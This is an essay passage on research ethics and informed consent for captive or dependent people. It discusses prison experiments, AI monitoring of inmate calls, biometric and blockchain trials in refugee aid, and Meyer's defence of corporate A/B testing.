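Research ethics has mostly treated these problems as questions of vulnerability, though Rogers explains in *Vulnerability* that scholars still dispute what the word means. The older approach was to list vulnerable groups, such as children, prisoners and the poor. Kipnis objects that such lists give no reason for including these groups and leaving out, say, homeless people or illegal immigrants. They also give researchers no guidance on what to do once they have found a vulnerable person.

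Kipnis proposes six types of vulnerability, each of which can undermine consent:

- Cognitive: the person can't take in and weigh the proposal in the time available. Kipnis interviewed women who had to decide about a complicated drug trial while in the process of miscarrying.
- Juridic: someone with formal authority over the person, such as a warden or an officer, may have an interest in a yes.
- Deferential: the person tends to go along with others, perhaps a respected doctor, while privately unwilling.
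- Medical: the person has a serious illness for which there is no satisfactory treatment.
- Allocational: the person lacks money, housing, care or some other good that taking part would bring.
- Infrastructural: the setting lacks things the study takes for granted. A consent form with a phone number for complaints is no help to someone without a phone.

In this scheme, a vulnerability is a warning to add safeguards, and research may go ahead once they are in place. Captivity and legal compulsion fall under the juridic type, and dependence mostly under the allocational. Secrecy doesn't clearly fit any of the types, because Kipnis assumes that the standard protections are already working and that somebody has explained the study and asked for consent. In the deployments discussed here, often nobody has done so. A reviewer who applied the six types to the asylum summaries would find several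 problems but could still miss that nobody had asked the people affected for consent.

The Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that a person acquires in particular circumstances and can lose again. Being a woman is not a vulnerability, but living as a woman in a country that denies reproductive rights adds a layer, and being poor there adds another. In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (2019), Luna rejects taxonomies as a practical tool and asks researchers to look for the layers in each case and deal first with those that set off others. Suppose one asylum seeker has savings, good English and a lawyer, and another has none of these. Both would get the same group label, but a researcher following Luna's approach would see that the second person's lack of a lawyer is the layer to remove first, because it makes every other disadvantage worse.

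The disagreement with Kipnis is narrower than it sounds, because both sides want to consider people's circumstances instead of relying on group labels. An ethics committee with twenty applications to read will probably find six questions more useful than a metaphor, provided it also considers circumstances the questions don't cover.

International guidelines have moved in the same direction. The 2024 Helsinki revision says the factors behind vulnerability may be fixed or "contextual and dynamic". It allows research on people in particularly vulnerable situations only if the research responds to their health needs and priorities, they stand to benefit from the results, and the work cannot be done with less vulnerable people. The last condition does not apply if leaving the group out would prolong or worsen its disadvantage. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research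 Involving Humans* were last revised in 2016 by CIOMS, a council founded by the World Health Organization and UNESCO. Guideline 15 likewise avoids treating whole groups as vulnerable. It focuses on features such as subordinate positions and life in institutions, and requires specific protections to match.

The revised Declaration of Helsinki also replaces "subjects" with "participants" throughout, out of respect for people's rights and agency (World Medical Association, *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions*, 2024). But "subjects" is the more accurate word for people who cannot refuse. Mollen and Klenk keep it on purpose when writing about technology tests outside the laboratory, because the people in those tests may never have agreed to take part.

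### What the prison cases taught

From 1951 to 1974 Albert Kligman, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments on inmates of Holmesburg, a Philadelphia prison. The inmates tested skin creams, shampoos and detergents. Some received dioxin, a toxic chemical, or mind-altering drugs that interested the US Army. They signed forms, and the experiments paid many times what a prison job did, which mattered especially to inmates who were awaiting trial and could not afford bail. Kligman did not need to threaten anyone, so undue inducement and exploitation describe Holmesburg better than coercion does. The inmates also consented without knowing what some of the substances were.

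In 1973 a Michigan court considered whether a detained person could consent to experimental brain surgery. The state had held a man for about seventeen years, most of them in a mental hospital, under a law on "sexual psychopaths". He and his parents agreed to an operation meant to reduce his aggression, and two review committees approved it. A legal aid lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard of the plan and sued. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* the judges held that valid consent requires competence, knowledge and voluntariness, and that a man whose release might depend on pleasing the hospital could not give it for a dangerous and unproven operation. During the case the court also found his detention unlawful, and once he could expect to go free, he no longer wanted the surgery.

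The judges were concerned more with the link between cooperation and release than with confinement itself. They accepted that detained patients could consent to established treatments. An authority might be able to remove that link, and the national commission that later wrote the Belmont Report took roughly this view in *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976). Its members visited prisons, met inmates who wanted the research to continue, and decided against a complete ban. But research that offered inmates no benefit would need a compelling reason for using prisoners, a fair choice of subjects and a high degree of voluntariness. To meet the last condition, a prison would need decent living conditions, a working grievance system, openness to outside scrutiny and a firm separation between research and parole. Few American prisons could have met these requirements, and medical experiments in them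 largely ended.

The US government then wrote rules for prison research that it funds, known as Subpart C, which took effect in 1978. They allow four main kinds of study:

- studies of the causes and effects of imprisonment and of criminal behaviour, with minimal risk and no more than inconvenience to the subjects;
- studies of prisons as institutions or of prisoners as prisoners, on the same terms;
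- research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis or addiction, after the government has consulted experts;
- research on practices that will probably improve the subject's own health or well-being.

The review board must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. It has to find that free volunteers would accept the risks, and that the rewards are not so large, by prison standards, that they cloud an inmate's judgement of those risks. Parole boards may not take participation into account, and researchers must tell inmates so beforehand.

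In 2006 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, found these rules too narrow and too rigid. They covered the about two million people behind bars but not the several million on parole or probation, whose liberty also depends on officials, and they did not apply to privately funded studies. The committee wanted one standard for all research on people under the control of the criminal justice system, with reviewers weighing risks and benefits instead of applying the fixed categories. In medical trials with a possible benefit, it suggested that prisoners should make up no more than half the subjects, so that free people would share the risk.

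Excluding prisoners from research can also wrong them. Kipnis recalls that during the early trials of HIV drugs, inmates justly complained that the rules protecting them were keeping them from the only treatments that offered any hope. The Declaration of Helsinki now requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. The harm of exclusion is a strong argument for including prisoners in tests of a drug, or of an AI tool that helps them find a lawyer or learn to read. It has little force for a system that listens for wrongdoing, because an inmate left out of the test loses nothing they would have wanted.

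### Coupling and the cost of leaving

Outside prisons, operators can make refusal harder just by choosing where to run a test. The Dutch city of Eindhoven used a busy nightlife street to test coloured lighting meant to reduce aggression. Before the trial, people could decide separately whether to go to the street and whether to join a laboratory test of such lights. The trial tied these choices together, so people could either go to the street and be test subjects or do neither. Mollen and Klenk call this coupling.

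Mollen and Klenk answer the objection that many ordinary options are coupled, as when drivers can't use a toll road without paying. They reply that drivers know about the toll, and that a road built as a toll road never existed in a free version, so nobody lost one. They concede that a free road that becomes a toll road does raise the same questions. In their view, how much coupling matters depends on how important the activity is to the person, how risky the test is and how much say the person has in tying the two together. A test in one of many supermarkets is a minor matter because shoppers can go next door, but the same test at a camp's only food distribution point is serious. A platform's tests of different pay rules on gig workers fall somewhere in between, depending on whether the workers can earn a living elsewhere.

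Research rules also promise that people may leave a study without penalty, and coupling can make this promise empty. *Moving out of the Human Vivarium* (Mollen, 2023) examines houses that researchers fill with new technology and rent to the people they study. If Petra changes her mind about a device in her own home, the researchers remove it, but if she lives in their house, she has to move out. A consumer group estimated that moving house in Britain cost about £7,000 on average in 2020, and the tenants attracted by a below-market rent are likely to be those who can least afford it.

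Withdrawing may still penalise Petra, even though the researchers don't intend to punish her and may never have promised her another home. Schaefer and Wertheimer had argued that someone who withdraws is entitled only to what the researchers promised. Mollen argues instead that withdrawing penalises people if it, rather than the research itself, leaves them worse off than they were before the experiment, whatever anyone intended. The prospect of that loss also pressures them to stay, which makes their right to withdraw worth less, just as a right to vote is worth less to someone who may lose a job by queueing at the polls. Mollen suggests that researchers should either pay the whole cost of leaving or take only temporary residents who have a home to go back to.

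Comparing with the time before the experiment works for Petra, but less well for people who arrive after a system is in place. An inmate who enters a jail next year, or a refugee who registers next month, will never have had a phone call or food ration there without the test. By that comparison, coupling the service to the test would not make them worse off. That can't be right, because an operator could then escape the objection by waiting for its population to turn over. Wertheimer's baseline works better here because it is what people in that position are owed, whenever they arrived.

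### The calls that trained the Securus model

Securus Technologies sells phone and video calls to people in American prisons and jails and keeps recordings, which it began using in 2023 to build AI models. One model used seven years of calls from Texas prisons, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, which is based on a December 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review. For about a year before that report, Securus had been piloting a broader model at sites it would not name. The model flags conversations that may concern a crime, and human agents decide what to do about them. Kevin Elder, the company's president, said the aim was to detect crimes that people are only thinking about. According to Scripps News, Securus says it could build separate models for particular states or counties.

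The pilot is an experiment, since the company is testing the model on live conversations partly to see how well it works. Few calls home involve planning a crime, so most flags may be wrong, as with benefit fraud. Each flag could lead to an investigation of a caller who has little power to contest it.

What an inmate can decline depends on which part of the arrangement we mean:

| Part of the arrangement | Can an inmate decline it? | Price of declining |
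|---|---|---|
| Recording of ordinary calls | Only by not calling | Phone contact with family and friends |
| Training on calls already made | No sign of any way to | None on offer |
| Live analysis in the pilot | Only by not calling, and without knowing whether the prison is a test site | The same contact, perhaps given up for nothing |
| Analysis of emails, texts and video calls | Only by not using them, if the model is running on them | The main substitutes for a phone call |

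Inmates can still use letters and visits where the prison allows them, but letters are slow and visits may mean a long journey for the family. Four of the five conditions are present: captivity, dependence on a single provider, ignorance and, for anyone who thinks staff would find sudden silence suspicious, fear. The fifth, legal compulsion, is missing because nobody orders inmates to phone home, so the arrangement can be described as voluntary.

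Inmates hear a notice that the prison records calls, and American courts have generally treated those who keep talking as having consented to the recording. The notice does not mention training AI on the recordings. Kipnis describes consent as a power to make something permissible that would otherwise be wrong, such as taking a neighbour's lawnmower. Lending a neighbour a lawnmower does not give them permission to rent it to others. Similarly, tolerating a recording made for security is not agreeing to its use in building a commercial product.

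Whether the arrangement is also coercive depends on what inmates are owed. Prisons have a legitimate interest in stopping violence and smuggling, and they have never needed inmates' consent to monitor calls for signs of either. If inmates have a moral claim only to monitored calls, then "be monitored or don't call" withholds nothing they are owed. It is much harder to argue that their claim to speak to their children depends on supplying training data to a private company, so "supply it or don't call" looks like a threat to withhold something they are entitled to.

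The charge of exploitation is easier to support. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison rights group Worth Rises, complains that Securus pays inmates nothing for their data and charges them while collecting it. The Holmesburg inmates were paid, though they ran far graver risks. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the charges, voted to raise the price caps from a 2024 reform by as much as 83%. The cap in state prisons went from 6 cents a minute to 11, raising the maximum price of a fifteen-minute call from 90 cents to $1.65. The new policy also lets companies pass on the cost of recording and monitoring, so inmates and their families may pay for the surveillance that collects their data.

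If a university had built the same model with federal health research money, Subpart C would probably have applied. A review board that included a prisoner or a prisoners' representative would have had to place the work in one of the permitted categories. The category for studies of criminal behaviour allows only minimal risk, which is hard to claim for a system that can trigger an investigation. Another category covers work meant to improve the subjects' own well-being, which the model is not designed to do for the callers. Subpart C does not apply to Securus because the company paid for its own work.

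The company could leave the calls of anyone who objects out of its training data, with little disadvantage to the inmate or the prison. It could name the test sites, and a prison could promise that no flag from a model being tested will lead to discipline unless a person has listened to the whole call. A right to opt out of live monitoring is harder to grant, because people planning crimes would be the first to use it. Live monitoring therefore needs some protection other than consent.

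Inmates' calls with their lawyers are supposed to be private and exempt from recording, but people in several states have sued Securus over the past few years, alleging that it recorded such calls, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Securus settled some of the suits and denies recording protected calls on purpose. An inmate who has heard of those cases may reasonably distrust the exemption and hold back even from a lawyer.

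Other authorities and suppliers are following. Ohio's legislature set aside $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse all inmate phone calls from 2026, the Marshall Project found. LEO Technologies, a rival supplier, launched a product in July that recognises who is talking (Stan, *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, 2026). The sheriff's office in New Orleans plans to have AI monitor calls from its jail (WRNO, *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications*, 2026).

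US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains migrants, has asked suppliers about building voice profiles from calls it has already recorded. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that when the agency was asked how long it would keep the profiles, it answered that it had not specified a period at this stage. The profiles would include the voices of the people detainees call. Those people are not in custody, but their past calls are already recorded, and they could keep their voices out of future recordings only by not answering when a detained relative calls.

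## Trials in refugee aid

Aid agencies exist to help people, so refugees have more reason to trust them than inmates have to trust a profit-seeking prison phone company. But refugees are often just as dependent on a single provider. Since 2002, agencies have tried iris scanners, phone records and blockchain payments on people in this position. Most of these systems were simpler than the AI tools agencies are now adding, and enough time has passed to see what went wrong.

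### Managing risk and introducing it

Aid work is always risky. A convoy carrying ordinary flour may come under fire, and a proven vaccine may spoil when the power fails. In *Do no harm*, Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald (2017) distinguish managing these risks from introducing new ones. An agency introduces risk when it brings an untested method into an unstable place, because people then face any harm from the method as well as the dangers of the crisis. They call this humanitarian experimentation. Agencies prefer the word "innovation", and in a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, the same three scholars complain that this sidesteps the laws on human trials.

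They divide the possible harms into those to the people receiving aid and those to the agencies, and list them under three headings:

- Distribution of harm: whoever decides how to hand out aid also decides who suffers when the method fails. In Kenyan camps, network faults in a biometric system delayed or cancelled food distributions. An agency may also treat refugees as fit subjects for tests that it would not run on anyone else, or collect data that others later use against them.
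- Resource scarcity: money and staff time spent on an unproven tool are not available for food or clinics. A tool that merely does nothing therefore still does harm, and agencies should compare it with the other help that the same money would buy.
- Legal liability and reputational damage: an agency may break data protection or telecoms law, and it may lose the trust that lets it work in a war zone at all.

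A system that works can also cause harm. In Kenya's Dadaab camps, a biometric system matched refugees' data against that of Kenyan citizens, which made it easier for the state to track refugees. Sandvik and colleagues also want the agency to have to prove that an untested tool is safe before refugees have to prove that it is not. They offer the list as a starting point, and it gives no method for weighing harms against benefits. This omission matters because the agencies' defence is mostly about benefits.

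### Iris scans for returning Afghans

After the Taliban fell in 2001, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, helped Afghans in Pakistan go home. Each returning refugee could claim $5 to $30 for transport, household goods and wheat flour, and some people claimed more than once. UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002) describes a month-long test of iris recognition that the agency began near Peshawar in October 2002. Everyone over 16 had to look into a camera before registering. Software compared the scan with all the earlier ones, and a match meant the person had already received the money.

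Refugees who declined the scan could still go home, but without the aid. The head of one family said he had first heard of the scans while queuing that day. Even so, the test did some good. One woman whom staff turned away had been through the process eight times because her husband forced her and their five children to keep going back. She was glad that the machine might stop him. Staff also no longer had to recognise faces. "How can they argue now," one staff member said, "the machine can't make a mistake."

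A year later staff had scanned some 202,000 people and refused about 1,000 of them. The agency had lowered the minimum age to six and reported, in UNHCR's *Afghanistan* (2003), that the technology had performed "flawlessly", though it had no way of knowing this. *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* (2021), by Jacobsen and UNHCR's former head of registration, Steinacker, explains that the agency stored the scans without names to protect refugees' privacy. If the software wrongly matched a newcomer with someone else's scan, nobody could look up whose scan it was, so the newcomer could not prove the mistake and officials could not correct it. Nobody noticed this problem for fifteen years. In the first days of the test staff made further checks before turning people away, but by 2003 the agency's stated rule was that a match meant refusal. The 1,000 refusals therefore show only how many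 people the software matched, and nobody can say how many of them were cheating.

A small trial could not have revealed the problem of false matches, because they multiply as the database grows. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a billion comparisons, the planned trial of up to 120,000 people would involve about seven billion comparisons and produce about seven false matches. A database of four million people would involve about eight trillion comparisons and produce about 8,000. If the error rate were one in a trillion, the larger database would produce about eight. Jacobsen's *Making design safe for citizens* (2010) described the programme as an experiment on refugees. The main concern in Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management* (2016), a summary of Jacobsen's 2015 article, is also that false matches would deny aid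 to people with valid claims.

The savings are uncertain too. UNHCR expected the test to cost about $2 a person. At that price, 202,000 scans cost about $400,000, or $400 for each person refused, many times the value of a travel grant. The scanners may have paid for themselves by discouraging repeat claims, but only a comparison with centres that had no scanner could have shown that.

UNHCR never repeated this design. Its later systems link each scan to a named person so that staff can check a disputed match, but named records are also useful to others, including governments.

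### The Rohingya register

Since 2016 more than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, have fled or been driven into Bangladesh. In June 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began to register them together, taking fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh then used the data to ask Myanmar which refugees it would take back. By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data. This was a registration drive and not a trial, but it is a clear case of a system causing harm while working as intended.

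UNHCR and the refugees disagree about what staff asked. UNHCR's *News comment* (2021) says that every family answered a separate question about sharing data with Myanmar, and that staff counselled families in their own languages, confirmed their consent at least twice and told them that refusing would not affect their aid. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 of them said they had believed that the data was only for the Smart Card, services and a count. One found a box ticked "yes" on his receipt after leaving the centre, though nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man whom staff did ask said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card."

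Twenty-four interviews cannot show how often this happened, especially as 21 of those people were on the lists that Myanmar had approved for return. UNHCR could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many families refused, but it told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority agreed. Bangladesh was hosting about 880,000 Rohingya, so if it left out everyone who refused, fewer than one in ten can have refused. Such a low refusal rate is possible, since many Rohingya wanted to go home once it was safe. But some had protested in the camps in 2018 because they feared this use of the data, and families who believed the card depended on agreeing would also have said yes.

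Myanmar approved about 42,000 people for return. All 21 interviewees on its list hid in other camps because they feared that Bangladesh would force them back. Bangladesh had not done so by June 2021, and UNHCR said that it had found no harm. But people who leave their homes to hide have surely suffered some harm, even if nobody comes for them. The danger was also foreseeable. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls writing in 2017 that the register could be used to force refugees home.

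### Building Blocks and tests that nobody sees

In 2017 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, began a pilot called Building Blocks with 10,000 Syrian refugees in Jordan's Azraq camp. Refugees paid for food in the camp's supermarkets by looking into a scanner. The system checked the scan against UNHCR's database and recorded the purchase on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. WFP wanted to cut bank fees, reduce fraud and protect people's data, and said it would decide on wider use after seeing the results.

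The World Food Programme's *People at the centre of humanitarian response* reports that the system saved $2.4 million in transaction fees in Jordan and that its blockchain holds no names or biometrics. Some refugees liked the system. In Context's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?*, one man said it was "better than before by far" because he could no longer lose his card or forget his PIN. But a mother of two said the scanner took two or three attempts to read her eye and that she would rather use a fingerprint.

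Cheesman (2024), in *Conjuring a Blockchain Pilot*, studied a blockchain aid project in Jordan and found that such pilots help agencies attract donors and protect their reputations. In a passage quoted by ICTworks, Cheesman says a simple database would have been enough. If that holds for Building Blocks too, most of the savings came from cutting out the banks, and the blockchain was used partly to attract donors.

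Madianou (2024) says in *Surreptitious experimentation* that refugees could not opt out during the pilot, because the system being piloted was the only way to receive aid. A UNHCR spokesperson told Context in 2022 that people who opted out would get the same assistance. Both may be right, Madianou about the pilot and the spokesperson about the rules in 2022, or the alternative may have existed only on paper. Either way, an alternative is not much use to someone who has never heard of it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Jordan refugee camp that runs on blockchain* describes a shopper in another camp who scans his eye, takes his receipt and may not know that he has used a new system.

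Madianou calls tests like this surreptitious experimentation. Once an agency runs all its aid through one system, such as a biometric database, it can test a new component by connecting it to that system. Everyone who depends on the aid then becomes part of the test without signing up. Because the till looks finished, people assume it is safe. The trial may also have no clear end. Building Blocks grew from 10,000 people to 106,000 in Jordan, and by 2021 it had more than a million users in Jordan and Bangladesh.

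This goes further than the coupling that Mollen and Klenk describe, because a shopper in Eindhoven can at least see the coloured lights. But Madianou also says that the aim of such experiments is no longer to learn, which makes it hard to see why they are experiments. WFP did learn that the payments worked and what they cost. Madianou is more convincing in saying that the refugees could not know what they were part of. The claim that biometric errors make the pilot a form of structural violence needs more evidence than general findings that the technology works worse on some groups. It would take a count of failed scans in Jordan, broken down by group.

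### Phone records in the Ebola epidemic

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 killed 11,310 people. As it spread, scientists, journalists and aid organisations urged phone companies to release call detail records, which show who called whom, when, and through which mast. The Economist's *Waiting on hold* (2014) made their case that the records would help fight the disease but had proved too hard to get. Supporters hoped to use them to coordinate the response and trace people who might be infected.

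Sandvik and colleagues write that in some places the organisations got the phone records, probably illegally. Nobody asked the phones' owners for consent. Even if the owners had known, they could have refused only by not using their phones, which people need in an epidemic to call for help. McDonald's *Ebola* analyses the legal risks, under both privacy and property law, of using the records without consent.

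Using phone records to trace Ebola was also bad epidemiology. Ebola spreads through contact with an infected person's body fluids, and a phone mast gives only a rough location, so the records cannot show whether two people touched. Erikson was doing fieldwork in Sierra Leone in 2014 and found another flaw, which was that people there lend, swap and give away phones (*Cell Phones as an Anticipatory Technology*, 2018). One teenager had owned six in five years. A health counsellor used four at once, one for each network, because calls between networks were expensive. The plan was modelled on a study of malaria in Kenya, which had used the phones of almost 15 million people to estimate how travel spreads the parasite. Rough averages were good enough for that study, but health workers had to find particular people to stop Ebola.

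None of the sources identifies anyone exposed by the leaked or shared records. The harm was mostly of the second kind in Sandvik and colleagues' list, because the records took attention and staff time that the response needed, though nobody measured how much.

### What an emergency excuses

Agencies defend their trials mainly by pointing to the people they would otherwise not help. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* reports that nearly 240 million people are in crisis while aid budgets are falling. According to WFP, 18 organisations in Ukraine used Building Blocks to coordinate $337 million in cash for three million people, and avoided $35 million of duplicate payments. The savings paid for aid to another 185,000 people for three months. These are WFP's own figures, but even half that saving would have helped many people.

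This is a good argument for better tools, and it shows why fraud checks are more than an insult to honest refugees. But it does not explain why agencies could not ask people first. To explain that, they must also argue that delay leads to deaths. UNHCR's policy allows staff to process data without consent in some circumstances, including emergencies. Sandvik and colleagues accept that an emergency could justify faster testing within limits set in advance. They object to the feeling that "something must be done", which leads people to consider the harm of waiting but not the harm of acting badly. Responsible Data, a data ethics forum, makes the related point that people assumed the experiment with Ebola records could not make a disaster worse.

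In three of the four cases there was time to ask refugees for consent. The Afghan scans went on for years. Syrians had lived in Jordan's camps for years before Building Blocks began. UNHCR and Bangladesh signed their data-sharing agreement in January 2018, five months before joint registration started. UNHCR says it counselled families individually and confirmed their consent twice, in a population of 880,000. If that is true, it is possible to ask for consent even in one of the largest refugee camps in the world.

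Medicine's emergency exception to consent is mostly for patients who cannot answer. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, doctors may enrol an unconscious patient in a study that cannot wait if an ethics committee has approved the reasons beforehand, and they must ask for consent as soon as possible. A refugee queuing for aid is conscious and can be asked. During an Ebola epidemic in Guinea, researchers asked patients' contacts for consent before vaccinating them in a randomised trial. Urgency can therefore justify a shorter explanation, perhaps one minute in the person's own language, of what the agency will do with the scan, who else will get it and how to receive aid without it. It may also justify delaying the longer explanation for a few weeks. It does not justify saying nothing, and once the emergency ends it no longer justifies a short or delayed explanation.

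The phone records are the hardest case because nobody could have asked millions of subscribers for consent in time. If consent can ever be waived, it can be waived here. But the justification then depends on whether the method can work, since the people affected cannot object to a bad one. A doctor who knew how Ebola spreads and a few phone owners in Freetown could have pointed out the main flaws in an afternoon. A committee that is short of time should reduce its paperwork before it skips that consultation.

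### AI tools and the agencies' own rules

The International Rescue Committee now uses AI in 20 projects. Annan (2026), in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, argues that aid groups should be among AI's strongest advocates if they have evidence, oversight and strict safeguards. WFP is preparing field trials of remotely operated vehicles that use AI, according to i24NEWS's *Artificial intelligence in the service of humanitarian aid* (2026). People living along the route cannot refuse a vehicle, but its makers can do much of the testing on empty ground. That seems wise, since Médecins Sans Frontières lost two of six prototypes when it tested delivery drones in Papua New Guinea in 2014.

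UN agencies are also analysing mobile phone data in trials to detect mass displacement, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). Phone data suits this better than it suited work on Ebola, because an agency deciding where to send tents needs to know roughly how many people have moved, not who they are. Shared phones and spare SIM cards will still distort the count. A map of where people have fled to would also be valuable to the army they fled from, so the agency has to protect it even if it contains no names.

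Refugees can easily refuse a chatbot that answers their questions as long as the agency keeps its help desk open. If the chatbot replaces the desk to save money, they will be no more able to refuse than the shoppers in Azraq. Co-liberative Computing, summarising Madianou's book *Technocolonialism*, cites a chatbot for Syrian refugees among the unproven tools that organisations have tested without proper consent.

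UNHCR's existing rules would prevent much of this if staff followed them. According to Human Rights Watch, staff must tell people, in a language they understand, why the agency wants their data and who will receive it. Staff must also assess the risks before transferring data, and should not give information on individual cases to the country a refugee fled. UNHCR's 2020 guide to deciding refugee claims requires fresh consent for any purpose the person could not reasonably have expected, which ought to include training an AI model on old case files. But in Bangladesh the agency did not carry out the full risk assessment, only several smaller ones. A former senior official told Human Rights Watch that UNHCR had no procedures to enforce the policy and that staff generally did not do these assessments.

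Under its 2019 biometrics policy, the ICRC builds no central database of the scans it uses to hand out aid. Each scan stays on a card that the recipient keeps, so governments have no database to demand and recipients can withdraw by destroying their cards. Nor does the policy treat consent as a sound basis for collecting biometrics from people who need aid, because they cannot freely refuse. Liz notes in *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency* that the ICRC does use AI and facial recognition to reunite separated families. This use is easier to justify because a relative has usually asked for the search, though someone hiding from a violent relative may not want to be found.

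Some critics want agencies to stop. York (2026), reviewing Madianou's book, reads it as a "mandate to halt certain experiments altogether". Human Rights Watch instead asks that independent bodies supervise the risk assessments and that donor governments insist on them before an agency collects any data, with an audit every year. Donors have leverage over agencies that refugees lack, but if Cheesman is right, many of the pilots are meant to impress those donors.

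## The argument that testing without asking is better than not testing

Aid agencies that test without asking usually plead urgency. Companies can argue that, even without an emergency, a firm that secretly compares two versions of a product treats its users better than one that picks a version by instinct and gives it to everybody. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer developed this argument after two scandals in 2014. If the argument is right, the problem with many of the deployments described so far is too little experimenting.

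### Facebook and OkCupid

The Facebook study mentioned earlier tested whether moods spread between friends. It ran for one week in January 2012 on 689,003 people who used the site in English, according to Scientific American's *Facebook Emotions Are Contagious*. The software hid some of their friends' cheerful posts from one group of users and some of the gloomy ones from another. The chance that it would hide each such post varied by user, from 10% to 90%. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

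Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported that moods spread slightly between Facebook users. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect that small supports the view that the study did little harm, but Facebook could not have known the size of the effect before running the study.

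*Emotional Contagion*, in the online social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, traces the outcry to complaints that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study. Cornell's review board had found nothing to review because Facebook collected the data. Verma (2014), editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote that the Common Rule did not prevent the researchers from using the data, but that Facebook's methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

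Researchers still rely on terms of service for consent. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on the social media platform TipTop in which software randomly assigned 1% of users to the treatment. The paper treats accepting the platform's terms as opting in. It also presents the users' ignorance of the experiment as an advantage, because people who know they are being studied may change their behaviour. These users did not consent by the standard of the Belmont Report, which requires comprehension.

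The dating site OkCupid went further than Facebook by telling its users something false. It showed a high compatibility score to pairs whom its algorithm rated as a poor match, to find out whether the algorithm worked or whether people got on better simply because the site had told them they would. Mollen reports that these users were more likely to start talking and sent each other more messages. The site told them the true score afterwards.

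### The A/B illusion

Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, explains the argument with an invented chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement. Every year the company sends them a letter about its pension scheme. The chief executive has a hunch that the letter would work better if it also told people how much colleagues of their own age were saving. The argument then runs as follows:

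- The company may send everyone the old letter, for a good reason or for none.
- It may send everyone the new letter on the same terms.
- Nobody knows which letter makes people save more.
- So if the company tosses a coin for each employee, nobody gets a letter that the company could not have sent anyway, and the company finds out which one works.

People who accept the first three steps but are outraged by the coin toss suffer, in Meyer's view, from the "A/B illusion". *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) describes this as the mistake of being more suspicious of assigning people at random to one of two conditions than of imposing one of them, untested, on everybody. Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris point out, in an article excerpted as The Living Library's *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, that OkCupid had been sending people on dates since its launch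 without knowing whether its algorithm worked, and hardly anyone called that an experiment.

Meyer's defence of Facebook follows from this. Before 2012, some studies suggested that friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, while others suggested that gloomy posts made users gloomy too. Only Facebook could run the test that would settle the question. Meyer argues that a company that ignored such evidence and went on making money would treat its users worse than one that experimented on them for a week.

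Despite the phrase "please experiment on us", the defence covers only low-risk tests that aim to learn what a practice does to the people who live with it. Those people must stand to gain from the answer, and secrecy must be necessary for a valid result, not just more convenient than asking for consent. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to find out how much money they can extract from their customers, and Meyer replied that these conditions exclude such tests. Another law professor, James Grimmelmann, feared that readers would take the article as permission to bypass ethics boards. Meyer rejected that reading, and favours both independent review beforehand and telling people afterwards.

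Meyer also says that the right choice is sometimes to stop a practice rather than test it or impose it untested. If Facebook adjusted its feed to swing an election, nobody should want a well-designed trial of how many votes it moved. Some new products, like drugs, are risky enough that their makers should have to test them on small groups before selling them to everyone.

### Do people object to the experiment or to what is in it?

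The A/B illusion is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers disagree about whether it is true. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people, most of them Americans who take online surveys for pay. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

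In one study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist that prevents deadly infections. The average rating was 3.93 when the director printed the checklist on every doctor's badge and 4.35 when the director put it on a poster in every treatment room. It fell to 2.74 when the director assigned patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. The researchers found the same pattern, usually weaker, for self-driving cars, retirement plans and poverty relief, though not for basic income. Healthcare staff reacted much as the public did.

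Meyer and colleagues analysed written comments from four of their experiments. Of the people who judged a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told those affected. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy made that complaint, although the people affected by the policy hadn't been asked either. Meyer and colleagues rightly treat this as an inconsistency, but people can resolve it either by dropping the demand for consent to tests or by also demanding consent to untested policies. The findings don't establish which they should choose.

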